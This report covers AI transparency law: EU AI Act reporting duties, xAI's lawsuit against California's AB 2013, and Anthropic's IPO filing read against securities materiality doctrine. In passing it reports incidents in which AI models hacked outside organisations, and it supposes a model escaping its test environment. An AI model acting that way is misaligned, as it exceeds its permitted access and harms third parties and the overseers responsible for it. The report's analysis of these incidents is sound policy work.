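The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), receives full safety reports on the most capable general-purpose models, while the public gets a summary at most. The office can therefore already compare any public summary with the full report behind it, as an Illinois auditor will be able to do with a developer's assessment from 2028.

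The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to fulfil these duties. The experts who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

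Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Zhipu are not on the list, although both signed the Seoul commitments. Meta and Zhipu must still obey the Act, but they have not committed to publishing summaries under the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

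### What each audience receives

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of its approval | Summary, under certain conditions |
| Model report (the risk assessment for one model) | Full text by the time the model goes on sale | Summary, under certain conditions |
| Serious incident report | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |
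| Details of architecture and testing | On request | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | Same as the public, and more on request | Summary on an official template |

The full model report covers subjects that developers guard closely. It must include a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work. It must also describe developments that change the overall risk, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient. Anthropic cut similar material from METR's published assessment, but a developer may redact its report to the Office only where national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets.

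Developers must give the Office outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a contract that a developer negotiated could still keep an evaluator's findings from the regulator. The Office may also never receive a model report for a model that a company uses only internally, because the report is due when a model goes on sale.

### When the public gets a summary

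Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories will publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The clause doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment.

Publication could often be necessary, because outside readers seem to help assess risk. METR, for example, found faults in Anthropic's staff survey that Anthropic had missed or ignored. A company could argue instead that publication is rarely necessary, since the AI Office already has the full report, but that reading is no better. The condition probably reflects the Act itself, which obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but has no general duty to publish the results.

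A company need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, and so may never have had a model report. This exception should matter less for a company's most capable model, because it is hard to claim that such a model is as safe as an older, weaker one.

When a company does publish, it may remove material to avoid weakening its safeguards and "to protect sensitive commercial information". The commercial ground is wider than California's, which covers only trade secrets. The Code does not require the company to mark what it removed or to weigh its commercial interests against the public's need to know.

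In the invented biology example, the test missed 30% of the questions the model could answer. The developer should give that figure to the AI Office as a limitation of its test. In the public summary, it could leave the figure out and report that the model scored below the limit. California's ban on misleading statements might prohibit this, but the Code's publication clause has no equivalent.

The clause doesn't prescribe a format either, so a developer could presumably use an ordinary system card to summarise a model report. Readers then couldn't tell how much of the full report the card reproduced.

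### The public summary of training content

The Act itself requires developers of all general-purpose models, not just the most capable, to publish one document, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The AI Office (2025) explained in a presentation that the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. It is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets. (California has its own training data law, which xAI has challenged in court.)

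The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with the developer, the model, the types of data and their overall size. The second part covers where the data came from, and the third covers how the developer processed the data, including how it respected copyright owners' objections.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template asks for different levels of detail about different sources to protect trade secrets. Developers must name large public datasets but can describe licensed data in general terms. For scraped websites, most developers list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, which would probably include a national newspaper but not a small blog. Developers report the size of their data only in broad ranges. One option for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion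 tokens (words or parts of words), so two datasets in the same range could differ 10,000-fold in size.

One advantage of this method over redaction is that no company can stretch a trade secret claim to withhold more, because the Commission decided in advance which details every developer may keep back. Anthropic told the Foundation Model Transparency Index that its main public data sources were proprietary, but for new models sold in the EU it must name its large public datasets and the websites it scraped most heavily.

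The template for public summaries lets developers withhold details even when those details are not valuable to the particular company. It also does little for safety, since it does not require developers to disclose how far the training data overlapped with their tests or whether the data included dangerous biological research. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), so developers may add such details.

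The AI Office's enforcement powers will not cover models already on sale before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Confidentiality and the power to demand documents

*Article 78*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, with exceptions such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings and can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Byrne's committee is not a regulator, so such sharing would not help it get the METR report.

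Article 78 restricts what officials can do with secrets and does not by itself entitle a company to withhold them. But a company can argue that a particular document isn't strictly necessary, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that trade secret claims would make the Act harder to enforce.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, under *Article 91* in its online edition of the Act. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply. If the information isn't enough, *Article 92*, in the same edition, lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum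 is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

More detailed procedural rules from July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), provide for access to source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The European Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. A developer that declines the Commission's requests risks a fine, whereas Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR.

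Later amendments to the Act have not weakened these powers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Omnibus, postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's edition of the Act marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 91 and 92.

### The first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their models hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office did so after finding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

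*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's models were in internal testing, while many of the Act's duties apply to models on the market. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

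The Hugging Face hack also showed how little people outside the AI Office learn under this arrangement. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true, because a notice to the AI Office does not automatically reach members of parliament or the public.

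### Whether secrecy produces better information

The main argument for the EU's design is that companies tell a regulator more when their competitors can't read the report. Anthropic's August risk report offers some support, since the company was franker about its pace of research in the private version. If the law had required developers to publish everything, Anthropic might have written only the more confident sentence that appears in the public version.

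But a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to get full answers from companies. The AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate, although this is weak evidence if the documents were public. The EU's power to fine companies for incomplete answers probably encourages candour as much as its duty to keep those answers secret does.

Critics can reply that outsiders can check neither the company nor the regulator. METR can tell readers when a summary overstates the evidence. The AI Office can force a developer to hand over the evidence, but has no duty to tell readers what it found. In the economists' models, an outside checker helps readers interpret a company's silence only if readers learn the result. Even without informing the public, the Office could protect people by making companies fix problems, but the public would have to trust it to notice them.

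The Office may lack the capacity to check these reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. If 5 to 15 companies each update one model report every six months, the Office will receive 10 to 30 a year. A team of that size can read them, but repeating the tests will be much harder. Outside experts could help, but Christoph considers the pool of qualified evaluators very small. The Commission must also consider any contracts an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous year, which may count against some of the people who know these models best. Any experts it appoints must keep what they learn confidential.

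Few outsiders can check the Office's work, either. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the procedural rules give only the accused company and its advisers access to the file, so they would give Hugging Face no right to read the evidence about the attack on its own systems. The duty to delete data may make it harder for a later inquiry to find out what officials overlooked. Anyone can request Commission documents under the EU's general law on public access. That law protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, an exception similar to the one Hattingh wanted for California. However, EU courts have often presumed that the Commission's investigation files are confidential.

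The Office could answer part of this criticism without revealing secrets. For each public summary, it could state whether it had compared the summary with the full report and whether the omissions changed how the risk appeared. Officials would have both documents, and Article 78 does not seem to forbid such a statement.

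## xAI's lawsuit against California's training data law

California's training data law, AB 2013, has no template like the EU's and no exemption for trade secrets. On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models and now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued to block it. AB 2013 does not deal with catastrophic risk, but other developers could use xAI's arguments against laws that do.

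### What developers must publish

AB 2013 applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, and to every such system released since the start of 2022. The only exemptions are for certain security, aviation and national defence systems. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the summary must address 12 topics, which include:

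- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how many data points they contain and of what types, with estimates allowed for datasets that keep changing
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- whether it includes personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
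- when the developer collected it and first used it

The law's 12 disclosure topics do not include how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. Some AI researchers still support the law, partly because keeping training data secret can hide such overlap, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

The summaries companies have posted are not very specific. OpenAI sorted the data for all its systems into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It said it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary, posted the day after it sued, also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes Anthropic's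 and OpenAI's summaries as general, particularly OpenAI's. An illustrator could not tell from such summaries whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

The EU template is stricter on this point because it requires developers to name their large public datasets and the websites they scraped most. In California, companies have withheld such details by writing in general terms, without any exemption. It is unclear whether that satisfies AB 2013, because the law does not define "high-level". The law also sets no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it under California's unfair competition law.

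### The property claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) applies this to training data in four steps:

1. The sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. They are valuable because competitors don't know them, and xAI guards them with confidentiality agreements and restricted access.
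2. Trade secrets are property.
3. An owner's main right in a trade secret is to keep other people from knowing it, so publication destroys the property.
4. California offers no compensation.

xAI calls this a "per se" taking, meaning one so direct that a court need not weigh anything against it. In case the court disagreed, xAI also argued that AB 2013 fails the test for a "regulatory" taking, in which judges consider the owner's expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action. On expectations, xAI says it began investing in its data in early 2023, well before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024.

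That argument is stronger for xAI's older models. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, so the law changed the rules for them after their release. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, when xAI knew it would have to publish a summary, although it may have collected some of their data before the signing.

California responded that the law does not require anyone to reveal a trade secret. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's account too abstract. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires companies to distinguish their secrets from what is generally known in their field. xAI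 had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

xAI can still fill in the details, and a court can let it do so under seal. A developer redacting a report under SB 53 would not have to prove its claim in such detail unless the attorney general challenged it.

Sokhansanj also argues that if the attorney general accepts the general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted, xAI will probably have to show why it would have to reveal trade secrets to comply when its competitors did not.

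### Pesticides and cigarettes

The leading case on forced disclosure of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell their products, pesticide makers had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency data about them. From 1972, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing it. In 1978, Congress gave the agency wider powers to publish such data, including when doing so would protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

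The Supreme Court held that publishing the data Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978 would be a taking, because the government had promised to keep it secret. The Court did not protect data submitted after 1978, when Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit it anyway, or before 1972, when the law had made no clear promise either way. For the protected data, Monsanto had to seek compensation from the federal government and could not get the law blocked.

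The Court's test was whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. An owner has such an expectation if it spent money on the property believing, with good reason, that the law would protect it. Hoping that the government will never ask for the information is not enough.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) was much more favorable to companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck the law down. Although Massachusetts had never promised secrecy, the court found, as Hattingh recounts, that Philip Morris could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

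xAI relies on two other parts of the cigarette ruling. The ingredient lists would have made it much easier for competitors to copy a brand, as xAI says dataset summaries would for Grok. And the court thought a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before destroying a valuable secret. Courts in California don't have to follow the First Circuit, though.

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, has been less sympathetic. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), it rejected a general challenge to an Oregon law that let officials publish drug companies' trade secrets about pricing when the public interest required it. xAI responds that such laws require officials to decide on each disclosure, whereas AB 2013 requires publication whether or not the public benefits.

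### How an exemption today could limit a law tomorrow

These cases matter for safety reports because a trade secret exemption could itself create the kind of expectation that courts protect. In the invented example, a developer's cheap biology test missed 30% of the dangerous questions a model could answer. If California amended SB 53 in 2029 to add Hattingh's public-interest override, the developer could no longer redact that figure. Its ability to resist disclosure would depend on when it ran the test.

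| Test run in | Law at the time | Developer's claim to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No duty to publish | Weak under *Monsanto*, arguable under *Philip Morris* |
| 2027 | Duty to publish, with a trade secret exemption | Strongest |
| 2030 | Duty to publish, with the override | Weak |

The developer that ran its test in 2027 could argue that it spent money on a new method while the law expressly allowed it to keep the method secret. This is why Hattingh wanted the override in the first version of these laws. AI regulation is so new that it is unclear what a developer may reasonably expect, and an unqualified exemption helps a developer argue that it could expect secrecy.

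California could reasonably reply that the pesticide law forbade the government to disclose data Monsanto had submitted, while SB 53 only permits a developer to redact a document whose original the developer keeps. Permission to withhold information under current law is not a promise that the law will never change. But a court that followed *Philip Morris* might find this distinction irrelevant, because that case involved no promise.

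California could also avoid most of the dispute by applying the override only to tests run after the override passed. The public would lose relatively little, because a model's test results matter much less once newer models have replaced it. But developers reuse their methods, so if the developer ran its 2027 test on a 2030 model, it could argue that publishing the new results would expose a method it had developed under the old rules.

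SB 53's redaction clause has a legal advantage for now. Sokhansanj calls it a "safety valve" because a developer that can redact its trade secrets has little reason to claim that the state took them. AB 2013 has no such clause, and xAI sued over it almost at once, but the law also gives developers no grounds to expect secrecy in future.

### Ways around the problem

A state that later wanted a stricter law could require disclosure in exchange for a benefit, as the pesticide law did after 1978. Hattingh suggests a registration, protection from some lawsuits or, "arguably", access to a market. Market access is doubtful because the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous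 products and information on their hazards. A law requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks fits that description much better than AB 2013 does.

The state could also pay developers for the trade secrets it makes them disclose. A taking is lawful if it serves a public use and the owner receives fair compensation, so a law that provided a way to claim compensation would be harder to block. But nobody knows what the description of a safety test is worth to a competitor, and a legislature might hesitate to commit to open-ended payments to some of the world's most valuable companies. Compensation would work better for a narrow override that exposed only a few secrets than for a law that required developers to publish everything.

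Finally, a developer's expectation has to be reasonable, and some laws already deny secrecy to safety information. Hattingh points out that part of California's Public Resources Code excludes certain "health and safety data" from trade secret protection, and that Pennsylvania's storage tank rules can require companies to disclose health and safety information even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law would have protected AI developers from some liability if they made public disclosures, from which they could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. A developer that knows about such rules would find it harder to claim surprise when a state applies the same principle to AI. But these rules cover particular industries, and may count for less than a recent AI law with an unqualified exemption.

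### The speech claim

xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent, and xAI cites Supreme Court cases that extend this to plain facts. It argues that the law dictates the content of its speech, which would normally trigger "strict scrutiny". California would then have to show that the law served a compelling interest and was tightly fitted to it. xAI also accuses California of discriminating between viewpoints, because the law exempts security and defence models and because, in xAI's account, its real purpose is to find data that the state considers biased.

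The state replied that dataset summaries are factual information about a product. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), it called them "classic commercial speech", which the government can regulate more freely. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), which the non-profit filed with 28 scholars and organisations, compares the summaries to ingredient labels on food.

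Bernal mostly agreed with the state. According to PPC Land, he reasoned that a law forcing a company to speak directly to the public usually faces strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. He found that AB 2013 probably does regulate commercial speech, because it helps people choose between competing models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and require no more than necessary. He rejected xAI's argument about bias because the wording it quoted came from a labour federation's lobbying material, not from the law or any legislator.

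Bernal also thought it "strained credulity" to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. To show that its sources are valuable, xAI explained that a legal model trained on less obvious sources of case law may outperform its competitors. A law firm choosing between two models would presumably also want to know whether one was trained on such sources, which makes the claim harder to believe. xAI answers that only people with technical expertise could use the information, but expert customers and journalists can explain it to other consumers.

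This was still xAI's best claim. Neither side had produced much evidence on whether AB 2013 demands more than necessary, and Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it. But he could not suspend the law without finding that xAI was likely to win.

### The vagueness claim

xAI's third claim is that nobody can tell what the law requires. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is not exhaustive. xAI says it cannot know whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages, or whether it may answer some questions with a simple yes or no. Bernal was not persuaded. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without any apparent difficulty, and the Ninth Circuit does not consider a list vague just because it is incomplete.

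The vagueness claim is also hard to reconcile with the property claim. xAI loses its secrets only if the law requires a detailed summary, yet it says it can't tell how much detail the law requires. The state defends AB 2013 by saying that general descriptions are enough. The more firmly it argues this, the harder it will be for the state to demand anything better than what OpenAI and xAI have posted.

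### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in the spring, and the court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it does, and developers must meanwhile keep posting their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so xAI's constitutional claims could continue whoever wins.

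The appeal judges' reasoning on speech could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three standards they could apply. Strict scrutiny would endanger nearly any disclosure law, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal chose, would let those laws stand but give companies a stronger basis for suing. California and LASST want a more lenient test for factual, uncontroversial statements about products, which would leave states much freer to require disclosure. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, expects the courts to side with California.

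A trade secret exemption would be little help against this claim, because xAI objects to having to publish at all. SB 53 could be harder to defend than AB 2013. A training data summary describes a product to people who might use it, while a safety framework sets out a company's policies on dangers that mostly threaten other people, so it is harder to classify as commercial speech. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies, in a case brought by X, another of Musk's companies. California could answer that preventing mass deaths is a far more compelling interest than helping shoppers, but under strict scrutiny it would also have to show that requiring companies to publish a framework is a narrowly tailored way to prevent those deaths.

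## Anthropic's stock market filing and the law of materiality

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose far more than AB 2013 requires of AI developers. Whether they may omit a fact depends largely on materiality, which is whether a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. Materiality works as a disclosure exemption, but readers can't see where a company has relied on it because the company does not list the facts it judged immaterial. Anthropic had to make many such judgments this autumn in the registration statement for its initial public offering (IPO).

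### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine risk factors on safety, six of them about the AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that about 90 of the 338 pages describe risks of all kinds.

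Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem.

Anthropic changed its passage on the threshold for AI-accelerated progress twice in the next two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions, which appear below alongside the August risk report and METR's findings.

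| Date | Document | On AI-accelerated progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Registration statement | Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | Anthropic has missed such an acceleration before and "may imminently meet" the threshold, but has not designated any current model as exceeding it |
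| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | Progress is about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic does not consider that this model meets the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Amendment No. 2 | Anthropic has met the threshold |

These statements may be compatible. The August report estimated how much progress had already sped up, the system card covers a single model, and the determination of 10 November concerns future models. METR's position was also less firm than it appears in the table, since Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

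Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It said it was still assessing the data and evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic had already said on 2 November that it was considering a change to its policy to keep humans in control of frontier model development.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public therefore learned from a paragraph written for prospective investors that the company had met one of its most serious safety thresholds.

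### Why the wording changed

Anthropic's own account suggests that it made the November determination because its expectations changed. The Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed it to meet the threshold based on expectations alone since at least July, so a rule change does not explain the determination. Either Anthropic came to expect faster progress or it became more willing to declare what it already expected. Dated forecasts would help show which, but the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment includes forecasts for future models.

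METR published its assessment three days after the "imminently" wording appeared, so the publication cannot explain that wording. The findings still might explain it, because Anthropic had to read the assessment before publication to redact it, and may well have known the main results by 2 November. Once the assessment was public on 5 November, anyone could compare those results with the prospectus, as Cotra did on 6 November.

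Legal liability gave Anthropic a reason to correct the text quickly. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Congress has protected many forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but not forecasts made in an IPO. Anthropic could still revise its draft in early November, but not for much longer. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, according to Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026), and trading began the next day.

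The sums at stake are very large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares. If the price fell $10 below the offer price because of a misleading omission, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion, roughly 8,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. (Anthropic could reduce the claim by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.)

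The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may have prompted some of the changes too. Its staff comment on draft registration statements, although the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, according to the cover page. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that a first amendment usually either answers such comments or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts. SEC staff could still have commented on the safety passage. The SEC normally releases its letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so any letters about this one probably won't appear before mid-December.

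Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive for the disclosure. IT之家 notes that sceptics regard a prospectus as partly promotional, so a claim to be close to self-improving AI could be sales talk. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would otherwise lose to its competitors. The economists' argument that companies hide bad news doesn't fit this case well, because the disclosure may have been good news for shareholders and bad news for everyone else.

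All of these pressures pushed Anthropic towards a franker statement in the same fortnight, and the public documents can't show how much each contributed. The edit of 2 November is easier to explain than the determination of 10 November. In the edit, Anthropic changed a warning that it might miss an acceleration into an admission that it had missed one. Several court rulings encourage this kind of correction.

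### How important a fact has to be

The Supreme Court set out the basic test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). TSC's shareholders had to vote on selling the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned a large stake in TSC. A shareholder complained that the companies had left out facts about National's influence over TSC. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower court's broader test, which covered any fact a shareholder "might" find important, because companies would protect themselves by overwhelming shareholders with trivial information.

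The "total mix" includes information investors can find elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already reported that AI was speeding up the company's work and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Repeating this in a prospectus would have added little. A formal finding that progress had doubled, or soon would, would have added more because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to that finding.

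In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and on how much it would matter to the company if it happened. Shareholders who sold their stock before a merger was announced had sued Basic for publicly denying three times that it was in merger talks when it was.

Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion. Its safety policy requires it to delay its next model if the model crosses a danger threshold, and the delay would cost shareholders $20 billion. If its staff think the chance of crossing is 2%, the expected loss is $400 million, or 0.2% of the company's value. If they later raise their estimate to 60%, the expected loss is $12 billion, or 6%. A 0.2% loss is probably too small to require disclosure, but a 6% loss probably isn't, even though only the forecast has changed.

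The Court gave no percentage at which a risk becomes material. SEC accountants accept 5% as a rough starting point for errors in financial statements but warn companies not to rely on it. A judge or jury might also give a small chance of ruin more weight than multiplying the two numbers would.

Companies often have good reasons to keep merger talks secret, but the Court held in *Basic* that a need for secrecy does not make a fact less important to investors. That need affects only whether the company has to speak. Basic could have declined to comment, but it could not deny the talks. Similarly, a developer may have a valid reason to withhold its forecasts for a future model, such as protecting trade secrets, but that would not excuse falsely telling investors that it expects no acceleration.

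### Weak evidence and half-truths

Safety evidence is often too thin to support a firm conclusion, and in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) a company tried to use this as a defence. Matrixx's most important product was Zicam, a nasal cold remedy. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, but Matrixx still predicted strong growth and called reports of the link unfounded. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the cases were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant.

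The Court unanimously disagreed. Doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. A few complaints aren't automatically material, but a court has to consider where they came from, what they describe and what else the company knows.

AI developers seldom have evidence comparable to a clinical trial. For example, the confidence interval for METR's benchmark estimate extended below Anthropic's threshold of two, but a company could not dismiss such a result as immaterial for that reason alone. A single case of a model escaping its test environment could also be material, especially if the developer's engineers thought it would happen again.

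In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC's Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements about shares, covers half-truths but not pure silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that a new international shipping rule was about to make much less useful, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule's likely effect. Its share price dropped by about 41% after it later announced a fall in storage contracts, and investors sued. The Court held that even if another regulation had required Macquarie to discuss the shipping rule, investors had to identify something it said that the omission made misleading.

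This gives companies an incentive to say nothing about model incidents. A developer that describes two incidents in an annual report but leaves out the worst may have told an actionable half-truth. If it describes none and makes no claim about its safety record, investors have no case under Rule 10b-5(b). The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, but it has to learn of the incidents first.

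Section 11, which applies to registration statements, also covers the omission of a material fact that the regulations require, and the Court contrasted it with Rule 10b-5(b) on this point. SEC rules require companies to describe the material factors that make an investment risky, so complete silence about a serious danger could have made Anthropic liable to people who bought shares in the IPO. Its future annual reports won't carry the same risk of private lawsuits unless it uses them in another share offering.

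*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) sets the rule for estimates and opinions in a registration statement. An honest opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If Anthropic had copied the public sentence from its August report into the prospectus and left out the private doubt about whether the factor exceeded two, buyers would have had a reasonable argument that the prospectus was misleading, though they would still have had to show that the doubt mattered to an investor.

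### Risks that have already happened

Most risk factors are about what could go wrong. The Ninth Circuit has twice allowed investors to sue when it already had.

In March 2018, Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. In April and July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault in October. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet* that a company can mislead investors by describing risks only as possibilities when some have already occurred. The court also said that repairing the fault had not necessarily made it immaterial. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

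The same court went further in 2023 in *In re Facebook*. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, although the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was still accurate because the business had not yet been harmed. The judges let the claim proceed, whether or not that harm had occurred, because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical.

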